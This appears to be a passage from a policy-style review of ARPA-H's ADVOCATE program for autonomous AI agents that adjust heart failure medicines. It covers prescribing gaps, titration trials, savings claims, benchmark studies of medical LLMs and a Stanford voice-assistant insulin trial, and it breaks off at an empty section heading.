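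Heart failure treatment varies widely between clinics. Greene and colleagues found that the share of eligible patients taking at least half the target dose of a drug ranged from 10 to 67 percent across practices. In a Dutch registry, the share of patients taking three classes of drugs ranged from 16 percent at one center to 76 percent at another, and differences between the patients could not adequately explain the gap. Some Dutch centers recorded no patients as unable to take a beta-blocker while one recorded 27 percent, so even the entry "contraindicated" depends partly on the doctor.

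Other European data make inertia look less common. *Clinical inertia in the treatment of heart failure* cites a registry in which only 1.8 percent of patients went without a beta-blocker for no stated reason, although 19 percent went without a mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist. These figures cover only whether patients received a drug, and doctors may prescribe one but leave the dose low.

Cost matters most for the newer drugs. CHAMP-HF patients with low household incomes were less likely to start sacubitril/valsartan during the year of follow-up. When patients stopped taking it, their practices blamed insurers and other system problems far more often than when patients stopped the older drugs. Even an agent that raises doses correctly can't help patients who can't afford the prescription.

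Many patients also don't take what their doctors prescribe. The POLY-HF trial combined metoprolol, spironolactone and empagliflozin, which come from three different drug classes, in a single daily pill. Its 212 patients were mostly Black or Hispanic, and 68 percent had no insurance. Drug testing found that 79 percent of the polypill group were taking their medicines, compared with 54 percent of those on separate pills, according to epocrates' *AHA 2025* (2025). The polypill group also had about 60 percent fewer hospitalizations and emergency visits for heart failure over six months. PACE-CME's *Polypill improves LVEF and increases GDMT use in HFrEF* reports that the comparison group received "enhanced usual care", in which the trial team also started drugs and raised doses. For patients like these, simplifying the pills may help more than improving how doses are adjusted. A patient-facing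 agent would have to check whether patients are taking their current dose before raising it.

Doctors sometimes keep their patients out of programs meant to help them. *Improving implementation of evidence‐based therapies for heart failure* reports that one hospital searched its records for patients who could join a remote program, in which navigators, nurses and pharmacists adjusted heart failure medicines under a specialist's supervision. The search identified 1,131 patients, but their own physicians excluded 831 of them (73 percent). Among the 218 who took part, beta-blocker use rose from 77 to 92 percent in three months. Some of the exclusions were surely sound. But doctors could also keep patients from using the ADVOCATE agent, because a doctor has to prescribe it before it can treat anyone.

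### What registries leave open

Registry data can't show precisely how much each of these causes contributed. CHAMP-HF practices recorded why they changed a medicine, but most patients' medicines didn't change. Some patients on a low dose may have felt terrible on a higher one years earlier, and clinic records don't always include this. The yearlong analysis also left out 293 patients who died and 1,763 with insufficient records, so it may not represent the sickest patients. Novartis, which sells sacubitril/valsartan, paid for the registry and employed several of the paper's authors.

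Registries also can't show how much a higher dose would help. Patients with healthy kidneys and high enough blood pressure tolerate more medicine, and they would probably live longer anyway. Researchers have to assign treatment at random to separate the drugs' effect from the patients' health.

### STRONG-HF: four visits and full doses

The most important such trial, STRONG-HF, tested whether doctors could raise doses quickly after a hospital stay. *Safety, tolerability and efficacy of up-titration of guideline-directed medical therapies* (Mebazaa, Davison and colleagues, 2022) reported on 1,078 patients from 87 hospitals in 14 countries outside the United States. All had been admitted with acute heart failure and were on less than full treatment.

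Half the patients went home to usual care. The others received at least half the target dose of three classes of drugs before leaving the hospital, and their doctors aimed for full doses two weeks later. These patients returned at one, two, three and six weeks for a physical examination and blood tests. Doctors were not to raise the dose of a renin-angiotensin inhibitor or spironolactone if systolic blood pressure was below 95, potassium was above 5.0, or kidney filtration rate was below 30. They held back beta-blockers if the pulse was below 55 or systolic pressure was below 95.

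A rules engine could easily apply those limits. But the trial's doctors also listened to patients' lungs, looked for swollen neck veins, and measured NT-proBNP, a substance whose level in the blood rises when the heart is under strain. An agent on the telephone can order the blood test but can't examine the patient.

After 90 days, 55 percent of the intensive group were on a full dose of a renin-angiotensin inhibitor, compared with 2 percent of the usual-care group. For beta-blockers, the figures were 49 and 4 percent. Even this effort brought only about half the patients to full doses of the two difficult classes, so nobody should expect an agent to do the same for every patient.

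Within six months, 15.2 percent of the intensive group had died or returned to the hospital with heart failure, compared with 23.3 percent under usual care. Intensive treatment therefore prevented about one such event for every 12 patients. Most of the clear benefit was in hospital readmissions. Fewer patients in the intensive group died, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

Faster titration also caused more side effects, or at least more were found during the extra visits. Low blood pressure affected 5 percent of the intensive group and under 1 percent of the usual-care group. Eighteen patients in the intensive group had high potassium, compared with none under usual care, and 14 had kidney problems, compared with one. Serious adverse events were about equally common, at 16 percent in the intensive group and 17 percent under usual care.

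The result has some weak points. Patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment. The trial's safety board stopped it early because the benefit looked large, and stopping early for that reason tends to exaggerate an effect. Few patients took an SGLT2 inhibitor, so the gain might be smaller among today's patients. Usual care also included little follow-up, with an average of one visit in 90 days compared with 4.8 in the intensive group.

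Mebazaa and colleagues think STRONG-HF's extra visits would not have helped on their own. They cite four earlier randomized trials of closer follow-up without rapid titration, none of which reduced readmissions or deaths. Another trial, GUIDE-IT, used NT-proBNP tests to guide treatment, but both groups ended up on similar doses and did equally well. STRONG-HF tested visits and doses together, so it can't separate their effects. Still, the earlier trials suggest that ADVOCATE's agent may achieve little by chatting, monitoring and reminding unless doses change.

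A later analysis of STRONG-HF shows how easily patients' health can distort comparisons between doses. Cotter, Deniau and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization of Evidence-Based Heart Failure Medications After an Acute Heart Failure Admission*, found that within the intensive group, each 10-point rise in the average percentage of the target dose was associated with an 11 percent lower risk of death or readmission. But doctors gave lower doses to patients with low blood pressure or more fluid retention, who were already at higher risk.

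### Titration at a distance and alerts for doctors

Several smaller trials tested whether teams could titrate these drugs with fewer clinic visits. Others tested whether an alert in the electronic record would prompt doctors to prescribe them. *Digital and algorithmic strategies for guideline-directed medical therapy initiation and up-titration* (Gautam, GC and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six of these trials, with 3,706 participants. The table adds VITAL-HF and PROMPT-HF to those six. The table's scores measure how close a patient is to full treatment, on scales that differ between trials.

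| Trial | Patients | What the trial added to usual care | Result, compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medly Titrate | 108 | Home readings, software rules and nurses, with doses reviewed every two weeks | 82% vs 54% finished titration in six months |
| Hózhó | 103 | Treatment by telephone and a home blood pressure cuff | 66% vs 13% filled a prescription for an additional class in 30 days |
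| ADMINISTER | 150 | Home data and patient lessons before a consultation | Score up 1.19 vs 0.08 in 12 weeks |
| AIM-POWER | 122 | An algorithm's dose advice to clinicians every two weeks | Score up 1.72 vs 0.44 in 90 days |
| VITAL-HF | 178 | Dose advice to clinicians, plus health coaches | Score up 2.0 vs 1.4 in six months |
| PROMPT-HF | 1,310 | Alert to doctors during outpatient visits | 26% vs 19% received an additional class in 30 days |
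| PROMPT-AHF | 1,012 | Alert to hospital doctors | 34% vs 34% received an additional class by discharge |
| BETTER CARE-HF | 2,211 | Alert during the visit, or a separate message | 30% with alerts and 16% with messages vs 12% started a mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist |

Medly Titrate comes closest to ADVOCATE's goal, because the system reviewed home data on a fixed schedule and people acted on the results. *Digital Platform to Optimize Guideline-Directed Heart Failure Therapy* (DeVore, Majmudar and colleagues, 2026) reports on AIM-POWER, which ran at 21 US sites. Patients measured their weight daily and their blood pressure and heart rate twice a day. The software used these readings to recommend doses, and clinicians made the decisions.

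VITAL-HF produced a smaller gain. DeVore, Green and colleagues (2026) gave patients in both groups a connected weight scale and blood pressure cuff, as described in *Remote digital intervention targeting heart failure medical therapy*. Even the usual-care patients improved by 1.4 points on the 12-point scale, perhaps because the equipment or being in a trial helped. Duke Health says the remote program did not increase hospitalizations or emergency visits, but a trial of 178 patients could have missed a modest increase. The company behind the platform paid for the trial.

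The alert trials had weaker results. In PROMPT-HF, the record system showed doctors which drug classes a patient was missing, with a link to the guidelines. After adjustment, patients whose doctors saw the alerts were 41 percent more likely to receive an additional class, according to *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease*. But about three-quarters of them received no additional class within 30 days. A similar alert for hospitalized patients made no difference.

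This gives ARPA-H an argument for autonomous action. If the patient-facing agent only drafts a prescription, a busy doctor may ignore it, just as doctors ignored many of these alerts. *Qualitative Analysis of a Remote Monitoring Intervention for Managing Heart Failure* describes a similar problem in a home monitoring trial, where clinicians' offices contacted patients after only 35 percent of alerts about symptoms such as swelling or nausea.

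But the successful remote programs also left decisions with clinicians. Unlike the alerts, these programs had teams assigned to review each patient's doses on a schedule. Hospitals could therefore get much of the benefit while still requiring clinicians' approval, provided that clinicians have time to give it.

None of the eight trials in the table has shown that its program prevents hospitalizations or deaths, and most enrolled too few patients to do so. Gautam and colleagues call for trials that measure those outcomes. The evidence for pharmacists is broader. Jurga, Vardeny and colleagues cite pooled trials in which patients with a pharmacist on their team had 28 percent lower odds of a heart failure hospitalization. The link between higher doses and better outcomes is well established for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, so a program that raises doses safely will probably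 help these patients. How much it helps depends on who takes part and whether they take their pills.

### Patients with a preserved ejection fraction

The six trials in the review by Gautam and colleagues enrolled only patients who had heart failure with reduced ejection fraction. STRONG-HF accepted patients with any ejection fraction, and 347 of them had one above 40 percent. High-intensity care appeared to help those 347 at least as much as it helped the other patients.

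This result is encouraging but hard to interpret. The 347 patients include some with a mildly reduced ejection fraction, and estimates from a subgroup this small are imprecise. Their doctors also raised doses of beta-blockers, which have no proven benefit in heart failure with preserved ejection fraction. The gain may have come from spironolactone, from closer attention to fluid, or from chance.

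The COPILOT-HF trial at Mass General Brigham compared a remote program, in which pharmacists adjusted medicines with help from navigators, with notifying and educating the patients' own doctors. The trial's record on Syfrah lists 503 participants with any ejection fraction. Its designers had to base their prescribing rules for heart failure with preserved ejection fraction partly on expert consensus, because new US guidelines had not yet appeared. *Rationale and Design of the Cooperative Program for ImpLementation of Optimal Therapy* explains that they used different drug lists for ejection fractions of 50 to 59 percent and of 60 percent or more. The researchers presented the results in November 2025, and Rolland, Øvrebotten and colleagues (2026), in *Digital heart failure management*, regard them as a lesson in overcoming clinical inertia. Because the trial was about prescribing, it can't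 establish whether those rules keep patients with preserved ejection fraction out of the hospital.

### Could people do the job?

The trials so far are good evidence for hiring pharmacists and nurses. STRONG-HF relied mostly on cheap generic drugs and ordinary clinicians. Hózhó worked by telephone in the rural Indian Health Service, which serves Native Americans, the group most likely to live in a county without a cardiologist. Neither program needed an LLM, and a health system could start a similar one now without waiting for the FDA to authorize an AI agent.

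A rough calculation can test the usual objection that there aren't enough staff. Jurga and colleagues put the number of Americans with heart failure at about 6.7 million. If half have the reduced type and each needs the 3.8 extra visits that STRONG-HF patients received, that makes nearly 13 million visits. A clinician who sees 20 patients a day for 220 days a year could handle 4,400, so the visits would take about 2,900 clinicians a full year. The county analysis implies that the country has around 40,000 cardiologists, and pharmacists and nurses could do much of this work.

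So the first round of titration looks expensive but possible. Keeping it up is harder, because new patients arrive constantly, kidney function worsens, and people stop taking their pills. No staffed program will call millions of patients every week, including on a Sunday night when someone notices swollen ankles, but an agent could do so at little extra cost.

Having staff doesn't guarantee that patients reach them, either. The Veterans Health Administration employs pharmacists who can manage heart failure medicines remotely, with the authority to change doses and an online dashboard to find patients. Yet only a minority of its patients with recent heart failure received such care, according to a trial record on Syfrah, and many of those contacts involved only monitoring or education. AJMC (2024) reported that before one trial there, each pharmacist averaged 0.4 encounters a month to adjust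 a heart failure medicine. An AI agent could also go unused unless a health system enrolls patients by default or makes it very easy for doctors to prescribe the agent.

Researchers are still testing the staffed approach. Tundra Space's *Pharmacist-Assisted Titration of Rx to Implement Optimal Medical Therapy for Heart Failure* describes a trial of 585 patients in which a central team of pharmacists and cardiologists advises other clinicians. The trial began in July 2026 and runs until September 2030, after ADVOCATE is due to end. If an ADVOCATE trial compares an agent only with usual care, as Kaiser Permanente's might, it will not show whether a pharmacist with the same software would have done as well.

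### The savings estimates

ARPA-H did not explain how it calculated its January estimate of $55 billion in savings a year or its September estimate of $28 billion for heart failure alone. Outsiders therefore can't check which costs it counted or how many patients it expected to use the agent.

The September figure is harder to believe. Jurga and colleagues put the direct health care costs of heart failure at $32 billion a year, so saving $28 billion would eliminate nearly nine-tenths of them. ARPA-H may have used the much larger total cost of all health care for people with heart failure, including care for their diabetes or kidney disease. It may also have projected costs into a future year or included lost earnings.

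Saving $28 billion a year across 6.7 million patients means saving about $4,200 per patient. If only half of them used the agent, it would have to save about $8,400 per user. Hospital stays are the most obvious source of savings. If each stay costs $15,000, the agent would have to prevent nearly 1.9 million a year, but US hospitals record only somewhat more than a million with heart failure as the main diagnosis. Most of the savings would therefore have to come from other care.

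Even the STRONG-HF result, applied to everyone, would fall far short. Avoiding 8 hospital stays per 100 patients over six months would save about $1,200 per patient at the same assumed price. This estimate is generous because some of the events the trial prevented may have been deaths. The trial's patients had also just left the hospital, when the risk of returning is highest, so the saving would be smaller for someone who has been stable for years.

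ARPA-H would also have to subtract the cost of the agent, the home monitors, the extra blood tests and the clinicians who handle escalations. Patients who take more medicine and live longer also need more care, which is worth paying for but adds to spending. And if pharmacists could prevent many of the same hospital stays, ARPA-H should count only the agent's additional savings.

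## Experiments with simulated patients and written cases

In the remote programs that raised patients' doses, clinicians made the decisions, even when software advised them. An LLM that did part of this work would have to choose the next step itself, or at least find the facts for a rules engine to use. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities on written cases and simulated patients, where a mistake harms nobody. None of the studies tested an agent built for ADVOCATE.

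### What each kind of test leaves out

Four experimental designs are common. Each could use the case of the 68-year-old woman who switched to a potassium-based salt substitute, but each would leave part of the agent's job untested.

| Test | How it might use her case | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exam question | A multiple-choice question about which drugs raise potassium | Everything about her in particular |
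| Written case | A paragraph giving her dizziness, her new salt and her last blood test, then a request for a plan | Finding those facts |
| Simulated patient | An actor or a second LLM who mentions the salt only in passing | Her body's response to treatment, and usually her full record |
| Mock health record | A copy of a hospital's record system, where the agent has to find her results and place an order | Talking with her |

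In an exam question or a written case, someone has already picked out the facts that matter. An LLM that recognizes the danger when a case mentions a salt substitute may still fail to ask a patient about it on the phone. A simulated patient can test whether the agent asks the right questions, and a mock record can test whether it finds the right results and places the right order. Managing a chronic illness also means changing treatment as the patient responds, so a good test would cover several visits, but most tests cover only one.

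### Medical knowledge and heart failure prescribing

The leading models now answer nearly every medical exam question correctly. In a study published in *Nature Medicine*, Google's Gemini scored 97.4 percent on US licensing exam questions, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. Scores were lower on open-ended health conversations, where OpenAI's GPT led with 88.0 percent and Anthropic's Claude scored 77.0 percent. Newer models still miss points on written cases. The AI data company Mercor scores answers to 100 primary care tasks against a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. Its *Best AI models for general practitioners* ranks Muse Spark 1.3 first with 74.5 percent, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 73.7 percent.

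There is less research on heart failure itself. *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a systematic review, describes an early study in which an LLM gave clear answers to a fixed list of common questions about heart failure. The study involved no patients.

A more demanding study, *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure*, compared four AI systems with emergency physicians on whether to start each class of heart failure medicine. ChatGPT agreed with the physicians about beta-blockers in 90 percent of cases, which was no better than chance. If doctors prescribe a drug to 95 of 100 patients, a program that prescribes it to everyone will agree with them 95 times without reading the records. The statistic Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. ChatGPT's kappa for beta-blockers was -0.02. DeepSeek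 did better on renin-angiotensin inhibitors, with a kappa of 0.40.

The disagreements suggest that the AI systems and the physicians were picking different patients for these drugs, and a study like this can't show which of them picked better. The systems weren't necessarily wrong, since doctors often fail to prescribe these drugs to patients who should get them.

### Google's AMIE over three visits

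The closest test to ADVOCATE's task used AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system from Google. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin et al., 2025) compared it with 21 primary care doctors from Canada and India. Trained actors played patients in 100 scenarios, 20 of them in cardiology. Each scenario had three visits by text chat, with new symptoms and test results at each. The actors went through every scenario once with AMIE and once with a doctor, and specialists rated the resulting plans without knowing whose they were.

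AMIE has two agents. One talks with the patient, and the other reads clinical guidelines and takes up to a minute to write a treatment plan. Atman and UpDoc also separate conversation from clinical decisions, but AMIE uses an LLM for both.

The specialists judged 88 percent of AMIE's plans appropriate after the first visit, compared with 74 percent of the doctors' plans. The overall difference was no longer statistically significant at later visits, but AMIE's choice of treatment scored higher at the second visit, at 85 percent compared with 71 percent. Its treatment plans were also more precise at every visit, for example about a drug's dose and duration. Some of that gap may be due to how much busy doctors are willing to type.

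Palepu and colleagues call AMIE's plans non-inferior to the doctors', which normally means not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Their description of the statistics includes no such margin, only tests for differences. Still, the doctors did not score significantly higher on any of the 15 measures of plan quality.

AMIE did less well on drug questions. Palepu and colleagues wrote 600 multiple-choice questions from US and British drug references, and pharmacists revised them. On the harder ones, AMIE scored 58 percent even when it could look up the answers, and primary care doctors scored 48 percent with the relevant drug label. The team had chosen questions that Gemini could not answer without looking them up, so they were harder than the questions that come up in everyday prescribing. The 2025 system ran on Gemini models that Google has since replaced.

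### Harmful advice and missing advice

An error of commission is doing something harmful, such as raising spironolactone when potassium is already 5.7. An error of omission is failing to do something the patient needs, such as repeating the blood test a week after a dose increase. Most scores combine the two kinds of error, although each needs different safeguards.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) separated them. The study started with 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, in ten specialties including cardiology, and added 1,000 variants that changed details without changing the right advice. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, with three physicians rating each one.

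The 20 LLMs and four commercial clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues calculated that taking no action carried a potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases, so even the worst system did better than no advice. Every model did worse on the reworded variants, so irrelevant details can change the advice a patient gets.

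These percentages assume that someone carries out the advice exactly and does nothing else, so they are not rates of injury. The grading software also often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up. A doctor might take these for granted, but an agent working alone can't, because follow-up in heart failure includes the potassium tests.

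*IatroBench* (2026) tested six models under a preregistered analysis plan and similarly found that average harm from omission exceeded average harm from commission in all six. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission, where higher scores mean more harm. Training a model to avoid dangerous advice may therefore lead it to withhold advice that a patient needs.

An older study of AMIE found the opposite. In *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (2024), specialists compared AMIE's assessments with those of general cardiologists for patients who might have rare, life-threatening heart diseases. Omissions made up 92 percent of the cardiologists' errors, while 65 percent of AMIE's errors were suggestions of unnecessary care, such as extra heart scans. AMIE searched the web and critiqued its own drafts before answering, which may have led it to add more.

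So the balance probably depends on how developers set up the system as well as on the underlying model. Wu and colleagues improved the general-purpose LLMs' scores by prompting them to be complete. ADVOCATE's developers could do the same, but this would lead to more blood tests and more calls to clinicians. Omissions matter because an agent that often failed to propose the next dose increase would leave patients on the low doses they already take.

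The ranking of systems also depends on the test. In the NOHARM study, clinical tools that look up medical references before answering beat the general-purpose LLMs. In the study that eMarketer describes, the general-purpose LLMs beat two such tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate. A hospital choosing a heart failure agent therefore can't learn much from the agent's rank on a general medical leaderboard.

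### Doctors who had an AI adviser

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study with 101 US physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six of the cases: two with ordinary references, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their plans. But physicians who used AI still scored below several leading LLMs working alone, partly because they left out many of the AI's good suggestions. If they had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their original plans and the advice they received.

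This seems to support ARPA-H's preference for automation, since some of the benefit disappeared when a human decided what to use. But the scoring may have favored the LLMs. Eight LLMs generated the list of possible actions that the specialists rated, and doctors may not write down advice they routinely give. The physicians also had to write each plan themselves, usually after only one or two messages to the AI. A doctor who only has to approve a finished prescription might accept more good suggestions, but also more bad ones.

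### Working inside a health record

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could carry out a care plan as well as write one. It set 100 tasks in a mock record system, using altered records of real Stanford patients. The agents had to search the record, decide what to do, enter prescriptions or test orders, and write a note. Tasks took an average of 27 operations. Software checked whether the correct orders were in the system, and an LLM graded much of the reasoning.

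GPT-5.5 did best of the 12 models, completing 46 percent of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 32 percent. Treatment planning was the hardest kind of task. No model other than GPT-5.5 completed more than 23.5 percent of the treatment planning tasks, while the best of these other models completed 43.6 percent of the diagnosis tasks.

The scoring may make these results look worse than they are, because an agent had to pass every checkpoint in a task, and tasks averaged nearly seven. An agent with an independent 89 percent chance of passing each checkpoint would complete only about 46 percent of the tasks. But a patient may need every step too, so a correct dose increase without the blood test that should follow it should not count as a partial success.

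GPT-5.5 was also inconsistent, completing 57 percent of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 28 percent all three times.

The two leading models rarely reached a plainly wrong conclusion. More often they left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. They also sometimes wrote the right action in the note without placing the order. For a heart failure patient, the note might include "repeat potassium in one week" when nobody has ordered the test, and the next clinician to read it would assume a result was coming. Conventional software could catch many of these missing orders by comparing each note with the orders placed.

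GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026 and still tops Liu and colleagues' leaderboard. Later models may do considerably better. A company developing an ADVOCATE agent can also design it for a few heart failure tasks, whereas PhysicianBench covers 21 specialties and gives every model the same simple tools.

### When the account is incomplete or wrong

*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to play patients who, unlike those in written cases, may not remember when their symptoms began. It used 300 cases and gave each patient two of six communication problems, such as poor memory, anxiety, rambling, or reluctance to admit to drinking. A second step checked the patient's statements against the medical record so that a confused patient would not invent diseases.

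The seven models playing the doctor lost 15 to 25 percentage points in diagnostic accuracy, and their conversations grew by 34 to 55 percent. In one case, a model recognized a heart attack after six turns with a patient who spoke clearly, but got the diagnosis wrong after 14 turns with a vague one. Smaller models lost more accuracy than larger ones. All seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the best commercial models might lose less. ADVOCATE's agent will also usually know the patient's diagnosis, but it will still depend on the same kind of conversation to learn that a patient is dizzy or has stopped taking a pill.

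AI patients may be easier to talk to than real ones, even when researchers design them to be difficult. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared LLM-generated patients with human actors in cases of respiratory illness. The LLMs reproduced the clinical content fairly well but differed from the actors in conversational style and how they expressed emotion.

A clinician's mistaken reasoning can also mislead a model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 models on cases that included such reasoning. The models made less accurate diagnoses and repeated some of the harmful next steps the clinician had suggested. Running a model several times and keeping only the steps that appeared in most of its answers reduced this repetition. For 10 of the 21 models, this method would have removed every repeated suggestion in the category that could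 lead to death. An ADVOCATE agent will read years of clinicians' notes, which may include a mistaken statement that a patient can't tolerate beta-blockers.

Results can also change when members of the public use the models. Oxford researchers found that people who used chatbots to work out what was wrong with them did no better than people without AI, even though the models had the necessary medical knowledge. According to Hi-News.ru's *Почему ИИ не подскажет вам правильный диагноз, хотя знает больше врачей* (2026), the problem was how people communicated with the chatbots.

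A patient-facing agent has an advantage here because it can phone the patient and ask its own questions instead of waiting for the patient to type the relevant details. But it has to keep asking good questions throughout a long conversation. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) studied online participants in simulated health chats and found that LLMs' weaknesses in structuring a conversation and responding sensitively became clearer as the chats went on. The participants were not ill, so they had less reason to become upset or hide something.

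### From simulation to the clinic

Simulations usually start with cleaner information than a clinic has. Wu and colleagues added missing details to their cases so that specialists could agree on the right advice. PhysicianBench kept much of the messiness of real records, but physicians still checked that each record matched its task. An ADVOCATE agent will have to work with conflicting medicine lists that nobody has corrected beforehand.

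Simulated patients also keep their appointments and answer the questions, but the POLY-HF trial found that many real patients don't take their pills. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, describes an 87-year-old woman with heart failure who doesn't take her medicines reliably. Her symptoms are worsening, her feet are swollen, her gait is unsteady, and her ejection fraction has fallen from the preserved to the reduced range. The treatment plan calls for guideline-directed therapy and counseling on taking her pills. A grader can confirm that a plan like this matches the guidelines, but can't tell whether she will take the pills or whether lower blood pressure will make her fall.

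The biggest gap is that treatment in a simulation rarely affects the patient's later condition. AMIE's scenarios spanned weeks or months on paper, but the visits took place a day or two apart, and the test results for each visit were scripted in advance. If AMIE had doubled a dose at the first visit, the patient's potassium at the second would have been the same. The study could show whether AMIE responded sensibly to a new result, but not whether its decisions would have led to good results. Developers could build a simulator in which potassium and blood pressure respond to the agent's doses, but its results would depend on how well it modeled a patient's kidneys, heart and habits.

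Researchers would need to test the same system on the same task in simulation and in real care to measure how much its performance drops. The AMIE studies allow only a rough comparison. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, used a later version of AMIE with 98 real patients before urgent care appointments. In the earlier simulated visits, specialists had preferred AMIE's plans to doctors' plans on several measures. In the clinic study, raters found no significant difference in how safe or appropriate the plans were, and they judged the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

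AMIE seems to have lost its advantage, but the two studies differed too much to be sure. The later version ran on a newer model without specialized training and was mainly used to take a history before a single appointment. The doctors had more information than AMIE did because they saw the patients themselves and received AMIE's notes beforehand.

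## AI agents tried on real patients

In Google's three-visit study, the researchers had scripted the patient's next test result, so doubling a dose could not change it. The closest precedent for ADVOCATE is a small randomized trial at Stanford with real patients and real test results. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues let a voice assistant adjust people's insulin at home (*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, 2023). Ashwin Nayak and Sharif Vakili later founded UpDoc, one of the three companies building a patient-facing agent.

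### The Stanford insulin trial

The trial ran in 2021 and 2022 at four primary care clinics. Its 32 participants had type 2 diabetes and needed to start or adjust basal insulin, a long-acting kind they inject once a day. Half received an Amazon smart speaker with the assistant installed. The other half got usual care from their own clinicians, an online log for their insulin and blood sugar, and a smart speaker that only reminded them to fill in the log. Each person took part for eight weeks.

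Before the patient began using the assistant, their clinician chose a starting dose, a target range for blood sugar on waking, and rules for changing the dose. Every day the patient told the speaker how much insulin they had taken and their latest blood sugar reading, which took about two minutes. The software applied the rules and told the patient what dose to take next. Clinicians could monitor the data and change the rules online, but they did not approve each dose change, so the changes were autonomous actions as ADVOCATE uses the term.

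| Result over eight weeks | Voice assistant (16 patients) | Usual care (16 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the blood sugar goal | 81% | 25% |
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Average dose changes per patient | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Insulin taken as directed, by patients' logs | 83% | 50% |
| Average change in fasting blood sugar (mg/dL) | Down 46 | Up 23 |
| Average visits to a diabetes professional | 1.3 | 1.3 |
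| Episodes of mildly low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

The assistant needed little help. Clinicians adjusted the rules for four of its 16 patients, once each, and 11 patients never contacted the research team after enrolling. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that the result was "not particularly mysterious", because patients with the assistant got about five times as many prescription changes from the same staff.

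With so few patients, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in the share of patients who reached their goal runs from 21 to 91 percentage points. Many usual-care patients also kept incomplete logs, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they had skipped their insulin or just not recorded it. Part of the difference in insulin use may therefore come from missing records, and usual-care patients may have had more low readings than they reported. The analysis also excludes seven people who were randomized but never completed enrollment.

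Neither group had a severe episode of low or high blood sugar. That is reassuring about the assistant's basic design, but a danger that affects one patient in 50 could easily fail to appear among 16 patients over eight weeks.

The trial's groups also differed in how often doses changed, with frequent changes in one and hardly any in the other, so a nurse who phoned every day, or an ordinary app with the same rules, might have done as well as the assistant. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the assistant with other apps that use similar dosing software.

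A trial of another insulin program suggests that adaptive software may add little when the alternative also provides dosing help. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomized trials, describes how Unsworth and colleagues tested a calculator for people with type 1 diabetes that adapted its advice to each user's past cases. Participants used it for 12 weeks and a non-adaptive calculator for another 12. The 33 people in the analysis did not control their blood sugar better with the adaptive version. They accepted fewer of its mealtime doses (79 percent, compared with 94 percent for the non-adaptive calculator) and reduced its doses by larger amounts.

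In heart failure care too, a patient who distrusts an agent can take half a pill and not mention it. The patient's blood pressure would then make the full dose seem tolerable, and the agent might raise it again.

### Why insulin is an easier case

The Stanford assistant used AI to hold the conversation and conventional rules, drawn from diabetes specialists' guidelines, to set the dose. The team wrote its software in 2020 and early 2021, before ChatGPT, and it was not an LLM agent. Atman and UpDoc also describe using AI for conversation and conventional rules for dosing in heart failure, so the trial is modest evidence for their approach.

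But the conversation was much simpler than the one an ADVOCATE agent has to hold. The assistant mainly had to collect an insulin dose and a blood sugar reading. It never had to identify a cheerful remark about low-sodium salt as a reason not to raise a dose. The LLM in a heart failure agent is most likely to fail at that kind of task.

Basal insulin is also easier to adjust. It is one drug, and a blood sugar reading at home every morning shows whether the dose is too low or too high. If it is too high, the patient often feels shaky and can eat some sugar, and the software can reduce the next dose. A large overdose can kill, but mistakes usually show up quickly.

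No single reading does this for heart failure medicines. The agent raises carvedilol toward a dose that worked in trials, and the patient may feel no different at that dose. The agent uses home readings mainly to decide when to stop. Several of the drugs lower blood pressure, so if a patient becomes dizzy, the agent has to work out which one to reduce, or whether the diuretic is the cause. It also needs blood tests for potassium and kidney function, which patients can't do with a finger prick.

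The trial's patients may have been easier to work with as well. They averaged 55 years old, none was over 74, and all spoke English and could use the equipment without help. Those with the assistant reported data on an average of 50 of the 56 days. Heart failure patients are often older and sicker, and they would have to keep reporting data for years. Nayak and colleagues cite several studies in which people struggled to keep using digital health devices.

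### From the trial to UpDoc's product

UpDoc's early publicity overstated the result. Both groups averaged 1.3 doctor's visits, but the company claimed that the AI-managed patients needed fewer visits to get their diabetes under control, as Fox reports in *UpDoc to develop conversational, assistant-directed AI providers*. The company also presented the study as a trial of its own platform, which by then ran on several LLMs, including GPT-4, although the trial had used none of them.

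Vakili has since given a more accurate history, telling Healthcare Innovation that the trial tested a research system that predated the company. UpDoc's current platform, which the FDA has cleared, is going into use at Stanford, Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health. Vakili acknowledged that real clinics always bring surprises that a study doesn't. These hospitals could find out whether the current LLM version works as well as the research system if they compare its patients with similar patients who don't use it.

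### AI that advises but doesn't act

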